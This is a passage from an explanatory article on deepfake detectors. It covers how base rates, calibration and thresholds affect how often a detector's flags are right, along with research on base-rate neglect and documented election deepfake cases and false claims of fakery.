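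Users who run several detectors and worry when any one of them flags an item will get more false alarms. With two independent copies of the example detector, this rule would catch 91% of fakes but wrongly flag 15% of real items. At a base rate of 10%, only 40% of the alarms would be right. Singh and colleagues abandoned a similar rule, which had made their system only as precise as its "most trigger-happy member".

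### Correcting a score for the mix it was trained on

Many detectors report a percentage instead of a verdict, and that percentage can depend on the base rate of fakes in the developer's data. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on data that are half fake, then tests it on separate data with the same mix and finds that 90% of the items scoring 90% are fake. The score is calibrated, but only for data with that mix. If 10% of the items the public uploads are fake, an item that scores 90% has only a 50% chance of being fake.

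The correction takes two steps. Dividing the odds that the score expresses by the odds of a fake in the calibration data leaves the likelihood ratio, which is the evidence from the item itself. Multiplying that by the odds of a fake among users' items gives the corrected odds:

corrected odds = odds from the score × (odds of a fake in use ÷ odds of a fake in the calibration data)

A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that an item is fake. In half-fake data the odds start at 1 to 1, so the evidence behind that score multiplies them by 9. Among uploads that are 10% fake, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the same evidence raises them to 1 to 1, a 50% chance that the upload is fake.

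| Score, calibrated on half-fake data | True chance if 10% of uploads are fake | True chance if 1% are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 80% | 31% | 4% |
| 90% | 50% | 8% |
| 99% | 92% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

Correcting a detector's scores for the base rate changes the probability assigned to each item but not the order of the items, so the detector ranks fakes above real items just as well as before. If a detector is calibrated on data that is half fake and flags everything scored above 50%, then at a base rate of 10%, some of the items it flags have only about a 10% chance of being fake.

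The distortion grows with the share of fakes in the calibration data. If 90% of those data were fake, a calibrated score of 90% would be no evidence either way, because the classifier could assign that score without examining the item. A score of 80% would be evidence that the item was real.

The formula corrects only for the proportion of fakes among uploaded items. It assumes that the scores were already calibrated, though many classifiers' scores are not, and that the fakes and real items people upload resemble those in the calibration data. A classifier calibrated on clean originals will still give wrong percentages for screenshots after the correction, so the developer needs to recalibrate it on items that have passed through the same apps as the uploads.

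### Test collections that are mostly fake

Many researchers use data that is mostly fake, so even half-fake data would be an improvement. In *SoK*, Layton, Tucker and colleagues (2024) compared 23 collections of deepfake speech, 14 of video and 9 of images with 15 collections that researchers use to train systems to detect computer intrusions. Attacks are a minority in most of the intrusion collections, as they are on real networks, but fakes are the majority in most of the deepfake collections. The speech collections are typically about 88% fake.

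The imbalance affects the detector as well as the meaning of its scores. The speech detector RawNet2 was trained on a standard dataset in which about 90% of the recordings are fake. When Layton and colleagues tested it on nearly 150,000 recordings of real people, it flagged 54.4% of them. After they retrained it with enough added real speech that only a quarter of the training recordings were fake, it flagged 0.09%. This probably overstates the improvement, because some of the added speech came from the same public source as some of the test speech. Adding real recordings also made the retrained detectors worse at catching fakes.

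Layton and colleagues give the example of a call centre that receives 4,400 calls a month, of which 1 in 1,074, or about four calls, is a deepfake. The managers choose the detector with the best published equal error rate. In the researchers' own test, that detector's equal error rate was 4.14%, but at its default threshold it caught 99.9% of fakes and wrongly flagged 26.9% of real speech. It would therefore catch all four deepfake calls but also flag 1,182 genuine ones, and staff would have to check every one. Layton and colleagues say that 1 flag in 333 would be right, although their counts give about 1 in 300.

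The scenario also includes a simpler detector with a far worse equal error rate, 25.5%. It would catch two of the four deepfakes, and about 1 in 200 of its flags would be right. The paper gives the number of genuine calls flagged as 38, but the detector's 8.8% false-alarm rate implies about 387, and only the larger number is consistent with 1 in 200. This detector would create a third as much work as the other one but catch half as many deepfakes. Which one suits the call centre depends on how much a missed fraud costs.

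These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that every fraudulent call is a deepfake, because the rate of 1 in 1,074 comes from benchmarks for call-centre fraud. The second is that the detectors run at their default threshold, which is a poor choice for such a rare event. At the threshold where the better detector's two error rates are equal, it would wrongly flag 4.14% of genuine calls, and about 1 flag in 47 would be right. A stricter threshold would help further. When Layton and colleagues raised RawNet2's threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, its false-alarm rate fell from 36.2% to 0.99% and its detection rate fell from 95.9% to 53%. The share of flags that were right rose about twentyfold, but only from 0.26% to 4.9%. These shares correspond to about one fake in 1,000 recordings.

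In the same paper, Layton and colleagues give an example at the other extreme, where the detector checks only images on websites already known for false news, and they assume that half are fake. If the detector catches 90% of fakes and flags 0.1% of real images, 99.9% of the images it flags are fake. At that base rate, predictive value hardly matters in choosing between good detectors, so they prefer the one that catches more fakes.

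### Why people overlook the base rate

In 1955 the psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen warned that clinicians who use fallible tests to predict rare events, such as suicide, make major errors when they ignore how rare the events are. Later experiments showed that most people make the same mistake even when they have all the numbers.

The best-known example of people neglecting base rates is the taxi problem, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1972. A cab was involved in a hit-and-run accident at night in a city where 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and a court has found that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. Participants estimate the probability that the cab was Blue. *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports that the median answer across many groups was 80%, the same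 as the witness's reliability. The correct answer is 41%. Of every 100 cabs, the witness would call 12 of the 15 Blue ones Blue, but also 17 of the 85 Green ones, so 12 of 29 "Blue" reports would be right. The witness is in effect a detector with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%.

In a version of the problem without the witness, almost everyone answered 15%, so people understood the base rate and would use it if they had nothing else. In another version, the two companies were equal in size but Green cabs caused 85% of the accidents. The median answer dropped to 60%, although the arithmetic is identical. Tversky and Kahneman argue that the accident figures suggest Green drivers are reckless, which seems relevant to this particular cab, whereas the number of Green cabs on the road does not. They call the first kind of base rate causal and the second incidental, and found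 that people commonly set aside an incidental base rate when they have specific evidence.

People with medical training often misjudge what a positive test means. Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978) gave 60 people at Harvard Medical School, 40 doctors and 20 fourth-year students, a problem about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Participants had to estimate the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease. Of every 1,000 people, 1 is ill and about 50 healthy people test positive, so the answer is about 2% if the test catches every case. Eleven participants gave the right answer, almost half said 95%, and the average answer was 56%.

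David Eddy (1982) asked physicians how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer. As *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry* describes the question, the woman had a 1% risk before the test, and the test had a detection rate of 79.2% and a specificity of 90.4%, which means that 9.6% of healthy women test positive. The correct answer is 7.7%, but about 95 of the 100 or so physicians put it at around 75%, according to a column from the Association for Psychological Science. They had apparently confused the share of cancers that the test finds with the share of positive results that are cancers. Eddy called his respondents an informal group, so the study doesn't measure how common this confusion is among doctors in general.

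### Bias or format

Researchers disagree about what these results show. Tversky and Kahneman see a bias in judgement, in which people judge a case by how well the specific evidence fits and give too little weight to background frequencies. Others argue that people reason fairly well about frequencies and fail because experimenters present the problem in percentages, a recent invention.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, tested the second view by rewriting such problems in natural frequencies, the kind of counts a person would gather by watching cases. A percentage version says that 10% of people have an infection, that 60% of infected people test positive and that 20% of healthy people do too. A natural-frequency version says that of 100 people, 10 have the infection, 6 of those 10 test positive, and 18 of the other 90 also test positive.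 So 6 of the 24 people who test positive are infected. The counts already include the base rate, so nobody has to remember to multiply by it. Johnson and Tubau's (2015) review, *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, reports that the share of correct answers rose from 16% with percentages to nearly 50% with natural frequencies. When Leda Cosmides and John Tooby used a frequency version of the Harvard question, 72% of answers were correct, against 18% for the original.

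Doctors also do better with frequencies than with percentages. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, a survey article that cites work by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, reports that about 10% of doctors answer such questions correctly when given percentages. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found that 46% did when given frequencies.

Researchers also disagree about why counts help. Cosmides and Tooby proposed that the mind evolved a specialised faculty for counting events, which cannot handle the probability of a single case. Critics replied that the structure of the problem matters more than the use of counts, and that natural frequencies make it obvious that the infected people who test positive are part of the larger group who test positive. Johnson and Tubau report that both camps now accept that counts help little more than percentages do when they do not show this nesting,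 a finding that supports the critics.

Neither base-rate neglect nor the number format explains all the evidence. Rewriting the question can triple the number of right answers, which should not happen if people simply neglect base rates. People also make the opposite mistake, sometimes giving the base rate itself as their answer. But a theory about number formats does not predict the taxi problem results, because both versions used percentages and a change in the story alone moved the median answer from 80% to 60%. Natural frequencies, which state the numbers as counts, improve accuracy and are worth considering when a developer words a result. In most studies, though, about half the participants who see them still get the answer wrong.

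A person who uses a deepfake detector is worse off than the participants in either set of experiments. The verdict is specific evidence about one picture, and the fact that most pictures are real is an incidental base rate, the combination in which Tversky and Kahneman found the most neglect. The result usually comes as a percentage about a single case, the format that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found hardest. The detector also does not supply a base rate, so the user has to guess one, and the guess may be too high. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants overestimated the chance of disease in common situations, both before and after they saw test results.

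Practice with feedback can help. Tversky and Kahneman note that people give base rates more weight when they make many predictions in a row, especially when they learn the outcomes. A fact-checker who later finds out which flagged items were real will develop a sense of how much to trust a flag, unlike someone who checks one video a month and never learns the answer.

### Which base rate applies

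Layton and colleagues found in 2024 that no study had measured how common deepfakes are online. Several figures have appeared since, but each measures something different, and a user who picks the wrong one can misjudge the base rate by a factor of a thousand.

The broadest base rate is the share of fakes among everything people post or see. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) reports an estimate by Hany Farid, a leading digital forensics specialist, that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. This is one expert's estimate, not a count. Widely viewed items are also a small and unusual part of what people post, so the share of fakes among all posts could be much lower or higher. "Fake" may also cover more than deepfakes.

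The rate for political deepfakes may be very different. Gulf Today (2026) cites a report in The Independent that about 16.5 million British adults, almost one in three, were exposed to political deepfakes in the month before the UK's May 2026 local elections. Even so, political deepfakes could be a tiny share of what people saw. Suppose, for illustration, that each adult sees 100 pictures and videos a day, or 3,000 a month, and that each exposed adult saw one political deepfake. Then about 1 item in 9,000 was a political deepfake. If the example detector scanned everything British adults saw, roughly 1 flag in 1,000 would point to a political deepfake. Some of the other flags would catch AI-made advertisements and cat videos, which are also fakes, but an election official may not be looking for them.

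Most people upload only what looks wrong to them, and fakes are more common among such items. BitMind's makers tested their detector on 814 videos from Chandra and colleagues' collection of suspicious media from 2024, and 385 of them (47%) were fake. This share is uncertain as a base rate because the labellers had set aside items they could not classify, and the mix also depends on where the collectors looked. Political collections are even less suitable, because a collection of known political deepfakes will be mostly fake however rare deepfakes are. About 86% of the images that Lin and colleagues used were fake.

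Fact-checkers see a third stream, made up of claims that have already spread and seem doubtful or harmful. Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) says the British charity suspected AI involvement in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025. It describes this comparison as anecdotal, not rigorous. Part of the rise may come from staff getting better at noticing AI. The counts also lack matching totals, but Full Fact published more than 750 fact checks and related pieces in 2025, or about 62 a month, and 27 would be about 43% of that monthly average. The share among pictures and videos could be higher, because many of the pieces concern statistics or speeches with no picture to check.

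Even so, the rise matters for predictive value. If Full Fact also published about 62 pieces a month in 2024, and all were items a detector could check, the base rate would have risen from about 6% to 43% in eleven months. The example detector's flags would have gone from 37% right to 87% right with no change to the software. A predictive value therefore needs a date, just as an error rate does.

The base rate is hardest to estimate for items disputed during a campaign, because nobody has published a reliable count of how many turn out to be fake. Forgers concentrate on candidates, which raises the base rate, but candidates also dismiss genuine recordings as fake, which lowers it. According to Gulf Today's account of Full Fact's 2026 annual report, misleading use of genuine material is more common than fabrication. A real photograph of a crowd with a false date may be disputed, yet a detector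 that calls it real is correct. An election official who assumes that most disputed pictures are AI-made will therefore trust flags too much, and may also read a correct "no fake found" as support for a false caption.

Another choice is whether to count items or submissions. A viral fake that 5,000 people upload is one item but 5,000 submissions. Counting submissions shows how often users receive a right answer, while counting items shows how many distinct pictures a detector wrongly labels. The two results can be far apart, since everyone who uploads a wrongly flagged viral photograph gets the same wrong verdict.

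### Reporting a range

Since the base rate is uncertain, a developer should publish predictive values for a range of plausible base rates. Layton and colleagues recommend including base rates ten times higher and ten times lower than the best estimate. If the best estimate is 1%, the example detector's flags are right 0.9% of the time at a base rate of 0.1%, 8% at 1% and 49% at 10%. Ho and colleagues suggest separate ranges wherever the base rates differ. The next table does this for three uses of the example detector, with assumed base rates informed by the figures above.

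| Use | Assumed share of fakes | Flags that are right | Unflagged items that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning a whole feed for political deepfakes | 0.01% to 1% | 0.1% to 8% | under 0.4% |
| Checking items that users find suspicious | 10% to 50% | 49% to 90% | 3.5% to 25% |
| Checking disputed items in a campaign | 20% to 80% | 69% to 97% | 8% to 57% |

The bottom row is probably too favourable. It uses the same 8% false-alarm rate as the others, but real items that cause disputes tend to be blurry, heavily compressed or strange. Ho and colleagues warn of the opposite error, that a false-alarm rate measured on deliberately difficult real cases will be too high for ordinary traffic. If the false-alarm rate on disputed items were 16%, the share of right flags would run from 52% to 95%. The range should allow for uncertainty in the error rates as well as in the base rate.

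A developer can narrow the range with data from the detector's own users. The simplest method is to draw a random sample of all uploads, flagged or not, and trace the origin of each without using the detector. If 30 of 300 turn out to be fake, the base rate is 10%, with a 95% range of about 7% to 14%, and between 40% and 59% of flags are correct. The report should count untraceable items separately, because leaving them out would bias the estimate towards easy cases.

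A cheaper method uses the share of uploads that the detector flags, which the developer can read from its logs. That share consists of correct flags and false alarms, so if both error rates are known, the formula can run backwards:

base rate = (share flagged − f) ÷ (d − f)

If the example detector flags 14.2% of uploads, the estimated base rate is (0.142 − 0.08) ÷ (0.70 − 0.08), or 10%. This estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. A test that produced 80 false alarms on 1,000 real items is compatible with a false-alarm rate from about 6.5% to 9.8%. Across that range, the estimated base rate falls from 12% to 7%, and the share of flags that are correct falls from 60% to 36%. If the detector flags only 8% of uploads, the estimated base rate is zero, and every flag could be a false alarm.

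A developer who examines only the flagged items cannot tell how many are false, because a false alarm looks just like a correct flag. Huang and colleagues could count their detector's false events only because they had the official index. For deepfakes, the nearest equivalent is a sample of uploads whose origins someone has traced by other means.

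## What false accusations and missed fakes cost in an election

The base rate helps predict how many mistakes a detector will make, but the harm from each mistake depends on the item and its timing. During an election, a missed fake can help a forged scandal spread, and a false alarm can help a politician deny a real one. There are documented cases of both harms, although a detector played a part in only a few.

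### Fakes that spread before anyone stopped them

In the last days of Ireland's presidential campaign in October 2025, a Facebook account called RTÉ News AI posted a video that looked like a bulletin from the national broadcaster. The video showed AI copies of a newsreader, the political correspondent and the front-runner, Catherine Connolly. The newsreader announced that Connolly had withdrawn, Connolly confirmed it, and the correspondent said that Friday's election would not take place. According to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025), the video stayed up for almost 12 hours and got almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares. The Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* reports tens of thousands of views on X as well.

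Connolly led her nearest rival by 38% to 20% in a poll the week before, and she won. Her supporters had more to lose than she did, because anyone who believed the video had no reason to vote.

Art O'Leary, head of Ireland's Electoral Commission (Coimisiún Toghcháin), told a parliamentary committee that his office found the video "within minutes", according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. If so, getting it removed took nearly all of the 12 hours. The commission had no formal powers over online interference in force, according to its *Annual Report* (2026), so it used the platforms' reporting channels to ask for the video's removal. The same makers had been posting on YouTube for over a month. In one of their other videos, described in RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election*, a fake presenter announced that 56% of ballots were spoilt, at a time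 when a real campaign was urging people to spoil theirs.

O'Brien and Culloty's monitoring group reported 26 AI-made election items to platforms during that campaign, and the platforms acted on 13 (*Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?*, 2026). YouTube acted on eight of nine and TikTok on five of ten, while Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn acted on none of the other seven. Most of the 26 had obvious flaws, so a better detector would have changed little.

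Slovakia's case two years earlier was harder, because the fake was a sound recording. Two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023, voters heard what seemed to be Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, discussing how to rig the vote with the journalist Monika Tódová. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) gives a timeline of that day. Former justice minister Štefan Harabin put the recording on his Telegram channel at 12:05. Former MP Peter Marček posted it on Facebook at about three o'clock, and the police published a warning about AI fakes an hour later. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP started work at 3:45 and published their finding shortly before ten that night. The recording drew more than 100,000 views, and a single Instagram post added 30,000.

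Facebook labelled the recording as false the same day, but it was still on Marček's page more than a month later. AFP's fact-checker, Robert Barca, knew of no affordable and reliable detector for AI audio, so he consulted specialists and pointed out passages where the intonation sounded unnatural. A good audio detector might have saved some of those six hours. Šimečka's party lost the election. Tódová was not a candidate, but she also had to deny saying things she never said. IPI, a press freedom organisation, describes the recording as one of the first known cases in the European Union of someone using AI to fake a journalist.

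A robocall imitating President Biden reached thousands of New Hampshire voters in January 2024, two days before the state's primary. It told Democrats, "It's important you save your vote for the November election" (Michigan Public, 2024). The state's attorney general warned the public the next day, before the polls opened, but nobody can know whether the warning reached everyone who had taken the call. Biden won the primary as a write-in candidate. Investigators traced the call to Steve Kramer, a political consultant. He received a $6 million federal fine, but a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

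No harm in these cases came from a member of the public checking the fake and getting the wrong answer. The robocall comes closest, because when two WITNESS staff tested a re-recorded copy of it, a detector rated the copy highly likely to be real. The Irish and Slovak cases show the harm a fake can do when people act too slowly. A detector's miss would add to that harm only if it delayed or discouraged a correction.

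### Real material that people called fake

A detector's mistake fed a political dispute in Myanmar. In March 2021, weeks after the army had overturned an election and seized power, military television showed a detained politician, Phyo Min Thein, saying that he had given cash and gold to the ousted leader, Aung San Suu Kyi. His voice and lip movements seemed wrong to many viewers. Some ran the clip through a free online detector, which flagged it as a deepfake, and shared the result. Specialists thought it was more likely a real recording, badly compressed, of a statement he had made in custody and probably under pressure. The flag drew attention away from the main problem, which was that a prisoner of the army could not speak freely. In 2022, a court under military rule convicted Suu Kyi of taking the money and gold.

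Hive made the same kind of error when it gave a genuine video of Benjamin Netanyahu in a café a score of 96.9%. Unlike most prisoners or bystanders, though, a prime minister can appear on camera again the next day.

In other cases, someone alleged fakery without using a detector. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to invent the crowd in a photograph from her rally at Detroit's airport, and said she should be disqualified for it. Thousands of people had been there, and press photographs and video showed the same crowd. The forensics specialist Hany Farid also found no sign of AI in the picture. The correction took about a day and came nearly three months before the vote, and the target was a campaign with its own press office.

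The dispute in the English constituency of Makerfield, in the week of its June 2026 by-election, took longer to settle. A photograph showed people with election material for Reform UK's candidate, Rob Kenyon, beside a man whose sign read "I would rather vote for Jimmy Savile than Labour". Savile was a television presenter and serial sex abuser. In a second version, the man held a banner with Kenyon's face. Lee Anderson, a Reform MP, shared this version as the original and mocked people for believing "the fake version", according to Full Fact's *Row over 'Jimmy Savile' banner images in Makerfield by-election* (2026). The forensics expert Siwei Lyu concluded that AI had replaced the banner in Anderson's picture. He found no evidence that the first photograph was fake, and one of the councillors in it later apologised for posing beside the sign.

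Anderson deleted his post after a few hours, but many posts calling the edited picture real were still online at the end of the week. People who believed him made both errors at once, rejecting a photograph that was probably real and accepting a fake in its place. Even Full Fact struggled to verify the first photograph directly, since the account that seemed to have posted it had disappeared, but the councillor's apology settled the matter.

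An allegation can do more damage where institutions are weak. In Gabon, a claim that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped spur a failed military coup, according to *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024). An allegation can also be too vague to correct. After riots in France in October 2026, President Macron said that AI images of events that never happened were circulating but did not identify any, according to the newsletter essay *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026). Some fake images were circulating, and no evidence has emerged that he meant any real footage, but people who had filmed the riots could not tell whether he meant their videos.

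### What a politician gains by crying fake

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. Schiff and colleagues measured it in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between 2021 and 2022. Each participant read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party and all out of office, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then saw no reply from the politician. Others saw an invented reply that called the story misinformation and either stressed that nobody can know what is true any more or blamed the politician's opponents. Participants rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

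The table shows the gain in support compared with staying silent, in standard deviations, for the two experiments that used both text and video. The second experiment was an exact replication of the first.

| Scandal reported in | Reply | February 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Nobody can know what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Text | Opponents are to blame | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Video | Nobody can know what is true | No clear effect | No clear effect |
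| Video | Opponents are to blame | No clear effect | 0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, 44% of people who read a text report about a politician and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false claim that the report was misinformation. Opposition also fell among supporters of the other party. The claim mostly failed against video, which is reassuring because the idea of the liar's dividend grew out of worries about deepfakes.

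Schiff and colleagues suggest that the November 2022 exception occurred because people had become more familiar with deepfakes (the share who had never heard of them fell from 22% to 8%) or because an election just before the survey had sharpened partisan feeling. The samples also came from different recruitment companies, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

A further experiment tested whether falsely calling a scandal "misinformation" wins a politician more support than simply denying it. For scandals reported in text, politicians who falsely claimed misinformation received 0.10 standard deviations more support than those who apologized. They received only 0.06 more than those who simply denied the scandal, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Politicians who lied about scandals before deepfakes existed may therefore have gained almost as much.

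In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed 182 people in a German sample one of two real clips of American state politicians slurring their words in a speech, and suggested that the speaker was drunk (*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, 2026). Participants then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or falsely claimed that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they lied, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised. The difference was about one standard deviation, ten times the advantage over an apology that Schiff and colleagues found with text.

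The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the experiment had no group that saw silence or a plain denial. Someone who apologises for being drunk at work has admitted it, so the gap may come as much from the harm done by the apology as from the benefit of the lie. Participants' belief that somebody had manipulated the clip explained only about a sixth of the effect. Most participants were also students judging foreign politicians they had never heard of. The study does provide evidence that people don't always believe video, since participants were on average undecided about whether the clip was genuine even after one politician had apologised.

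Party loyalty makes it easier to accept the lie that a real video is fake. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, found that people often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a leading figure of their own party in a scandal. Fact-checks seem to help. A published summary of work by Schiff and colleagues reports another experiment in which fact-checking eliminated the liar's gains.

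These politicians had no detector result to cite, only their own word, which may be why most of their claims failed against video. A flag from an apparently neutral tool seems likely to make such a claim more persuasive, but these experiments did not test that.

### Whether fakes have changed votes

Slovakia is the usual example of a deepfake deciding an election. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) states flatly that a deepfake recording swung the vote. Šimečka's party led in exit polls but lost to the party of Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine.

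De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, give other reasons for Fico's win. His distrustful supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters, so the polls probably understated his support. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, more than half already believed stories about election manipulation, and sympathy for Russia was long-standing. The recording is also unlikely to have decided the election. Fico's party won by about 148,000 votes, so about 74,000 people would have had to switch directly from one party to the other because of it. That is more than half of the roughly 130,000 known views, even if every view came from a different voter. The view count excludes private messages and chain emails, and the recording may still have had a smaller effect on turnout or on minor parties.

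R Street Institute's *AI and the 2024 Election Part III* finds no evidence that deepfakes meaningfully affected the result of the 2024 US election, though some people probably believed particular fakes. Forgers had simpler methods. In PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, social scientist Herbert Chang says that traditional formats were still more effective. Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* cites a News Literacy Project count in which "cheap fakes", made by ordinary editing or false captions, appeared seven times as often as AI content.

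Experiments find larger effects than election studies do. According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, deepfakes made by Barari and colleagues convinced over 40% of a representative sample of Americans that a made-up scandal had happened, about as many as fake headlines or audio did. Unlike Barari and colleagues, Dan (2025) found a difference between video and text in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, which tested 2,085 people. Fake scandal videos damaged an innocent politician's reputation and changed voting intentions, whether made with AI or cruder editing, but text-only fakes did not. Fact-checks reduced the damage.

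These findings are compatible with small effects in real elections, because an experiment shows every participant the fake and asks for their opinion soon afterwards. In a campaign, few voters see any one fake, many have already decided, and the victim responds. No election is known to have been decided by a deepfake. The evidence does not rule out effects in a very close race, and nobody can measure the votes people withheld because a fake told them to stay at home.

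### How the harms compare

If the example detector checks 1,000 disputed campaign items and 200 are fake, it misses 60 fakes and wrongly flags 64 real items. The two errors are about equally common, so which does more total damage depends on how harmful each one is. If only 10 of the 1,000 are fake, it misses 3 and wrongly flags 79 real items. A miss would then have to be about 26 times as harmful as a false alarm for the misses to do as much total damage.

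A missed fake usually affects more people at once than a false accusation does. The fakes that cause trouble are the viral ones, and the documented cases reached between thousands and more than 100,000 people. The harm falls mainly on the candidate and on voters, and sometimes on a third person, such as Tódová, whose voice or face the forger used. Candidates can usually respond publicly within hours.

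A false accusation often first harms the person who took the picture or made the recording, who may have no audience and good reasons to stay anonymous. It then harms voters, who lose a true piece of information. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, uses the term "perceived AI deepfake" for genuine content that people assume to be artificial, and warns that this mistake teaches people to reject unwelcome facts. When genuine content is rejected, a witness to an atrocity has much more at stake than a politician with a disputed crowd photograph.

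Whether a detector's error can be corrected depends mostly on what other evidence exists. Thousands of witnesses could confirm that Harris's crowd was real, and an election office can confirm whether it has cancelled an election. A recording of a private conversation often has no witnesses except the people accused in it, so it is hard to prove whether the recording is real or forged. Either error by a detector would probably do the most harm with recordings of this kind, such as the Slovak audio.

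### The case for fearing misses more

A voter who stays at home because of a fake cannot vote the following week instead. Some of the damage to a candidate may also outlast the correction. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment with over 3,000 American and Dutch adults, some of whom watched a fabricated speech by Nancy Pelosi or the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma. The fakes hurt the politicians' reputations even when viewers realised they were fake. A mistaken "no fake found" result could increase the harm, because careful people check before they share, and their friends trust them.

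R Street Institute points out that when a fake attacks a candidate, the candidate's side has every reason to expose it, but fakes about how the election is run have no such natural opponent. It cites a video from Bucks County, Pennsylvania, that purported to show someone destroying ballots, which officials had to rebut themselves.

The main weakness in this case is that officials can refute the most dangerous fakes, those about when and whether people can vote, without a detector.

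### The case for fearing false accusations more

A fake that a detector misses would have circulated anyway, but a false alarm creates new evidence that a real recording is fake. This evidence appears authoritative because it comes from a politically neutral tool. Public figures who want to deny something real could then cite it to support their denial, which the politicians in the experiments could not do. They could also try several free detectors and publish only the result that supported them, and a person with a genuine recording could do little to prevent this.

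The people harmed by false accusations are the least able to recover from them. A candidate impersonated in a deepfake can turn to lawyers and reporters, but a bystander who filmed a candidate's outburst may have only a phone and a compressed copy on a messaging app to answer a detector's score of "87% AI-generated".

There is weaker evidence for another common argument, that false claims of fakery destroy trust in all media. Schiff and colleagues found no drop in trust compared with silence, and Grohmann and colleagues found none compared with an apology. Both studies measured a single exposure, so repeated claims over a campaign might have a larger effect.

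A false accusation seems worse than a missed fake when the item shows what a real person did, because the tool itself causes the harm, often to a private individual. A missed fake seems worse when the item tells people how, when or whether to vote and officials are slow to respond. The two errors are about equally bad for a fabricated recording of a private conversation.

### The last days before a vote

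Close to an election, there is less time to correct either a false accusation or a missed fake. The Slovak fact-check came almost ten hours after the recording appeared on Telegram, during a legal "silence period" in which media may not discuss the election. De Nadal and Jančárik think the timing amplified the recording's effect. Vijay Rangarajan, chief executive of the UK's Electoral Commission, estimates that a fake takes about three hours to go viral. According to Ball (2026), in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*, he also said that a fake like the Irish one would "move a significant amount of votes" in Britain, though this is his judgement about an event that has not happened there.

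Fakes may also become more common as key election events approach. Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, found that deepfake activity rose before key events in the 2024 US presidential race, and that likes and comments surged at the same times. A higher base rate of fakes makes a detector's flag more likely to be right, but it also makes it more plausible when someone falsely claims that a real recording is fake.

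An approaching election most helps a politician who falsely dismisses a genuine recording as fake. If the politician does this on Wednesday, the doubt needs to last only until Friday's vote. If an investigator proves the recording real on Saturday, the person who made it recovers their reputation, but the voters have already chosen without knowing it was real. A month earlier, the error could have been corrected before they voted.

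Tracing an original file or finding a second witness can take days, so in the final hours before a vote people have little to go on except a detector's verdict. False accusations and missed fakes therefore do more harm then than at any other time in the campaign. A formula that sets the detector's threshold based on those harms would need different figures on the eve of the vote than a month earlier.

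## Where to set the threshold

When a developer lowers a detector's threshold, the tool catches more fakes but also flags more real items as fake. The best setting depends on how well the detector separates fakes from real items, how common fakes are, and how much harm each kind of error does. Signal detection theory combines these in one calculation. Engineers developed it for radar, David Green and John Swets applied it to human perception in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966), and doctors and weather forecasters have since used it.

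### Overlapping scores

If a developer runs a detector on thousands of real items and thousands of fakes and plots how often each score occurs, the plot has two humps, with real items at the lower end of the scale and fakes at the higher end. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the idea with eye pressure, which tends to be high in people with glaucoma. In its invented figures, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading of 25 can come from either, so any threshold will misjudge some eyes.

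The sensitivity index, d' (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two humps, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the scores spread). The simplest version of the theory assumes that both humps are bell-shaped and equally wide. A d' of 0 means that the humps coincide and the detector does no better than guessing.

You can calculate d' from a detector's two error rates. The example detector flags 8% of real items, so its threshold is 1.41 standard deviations above the average real score. It catches 70% of fakes, so the threshold is 0.52 standard deviations below the average fake score. The two averages are therefore 1.93 standard deviations apart, and that distance is d'.

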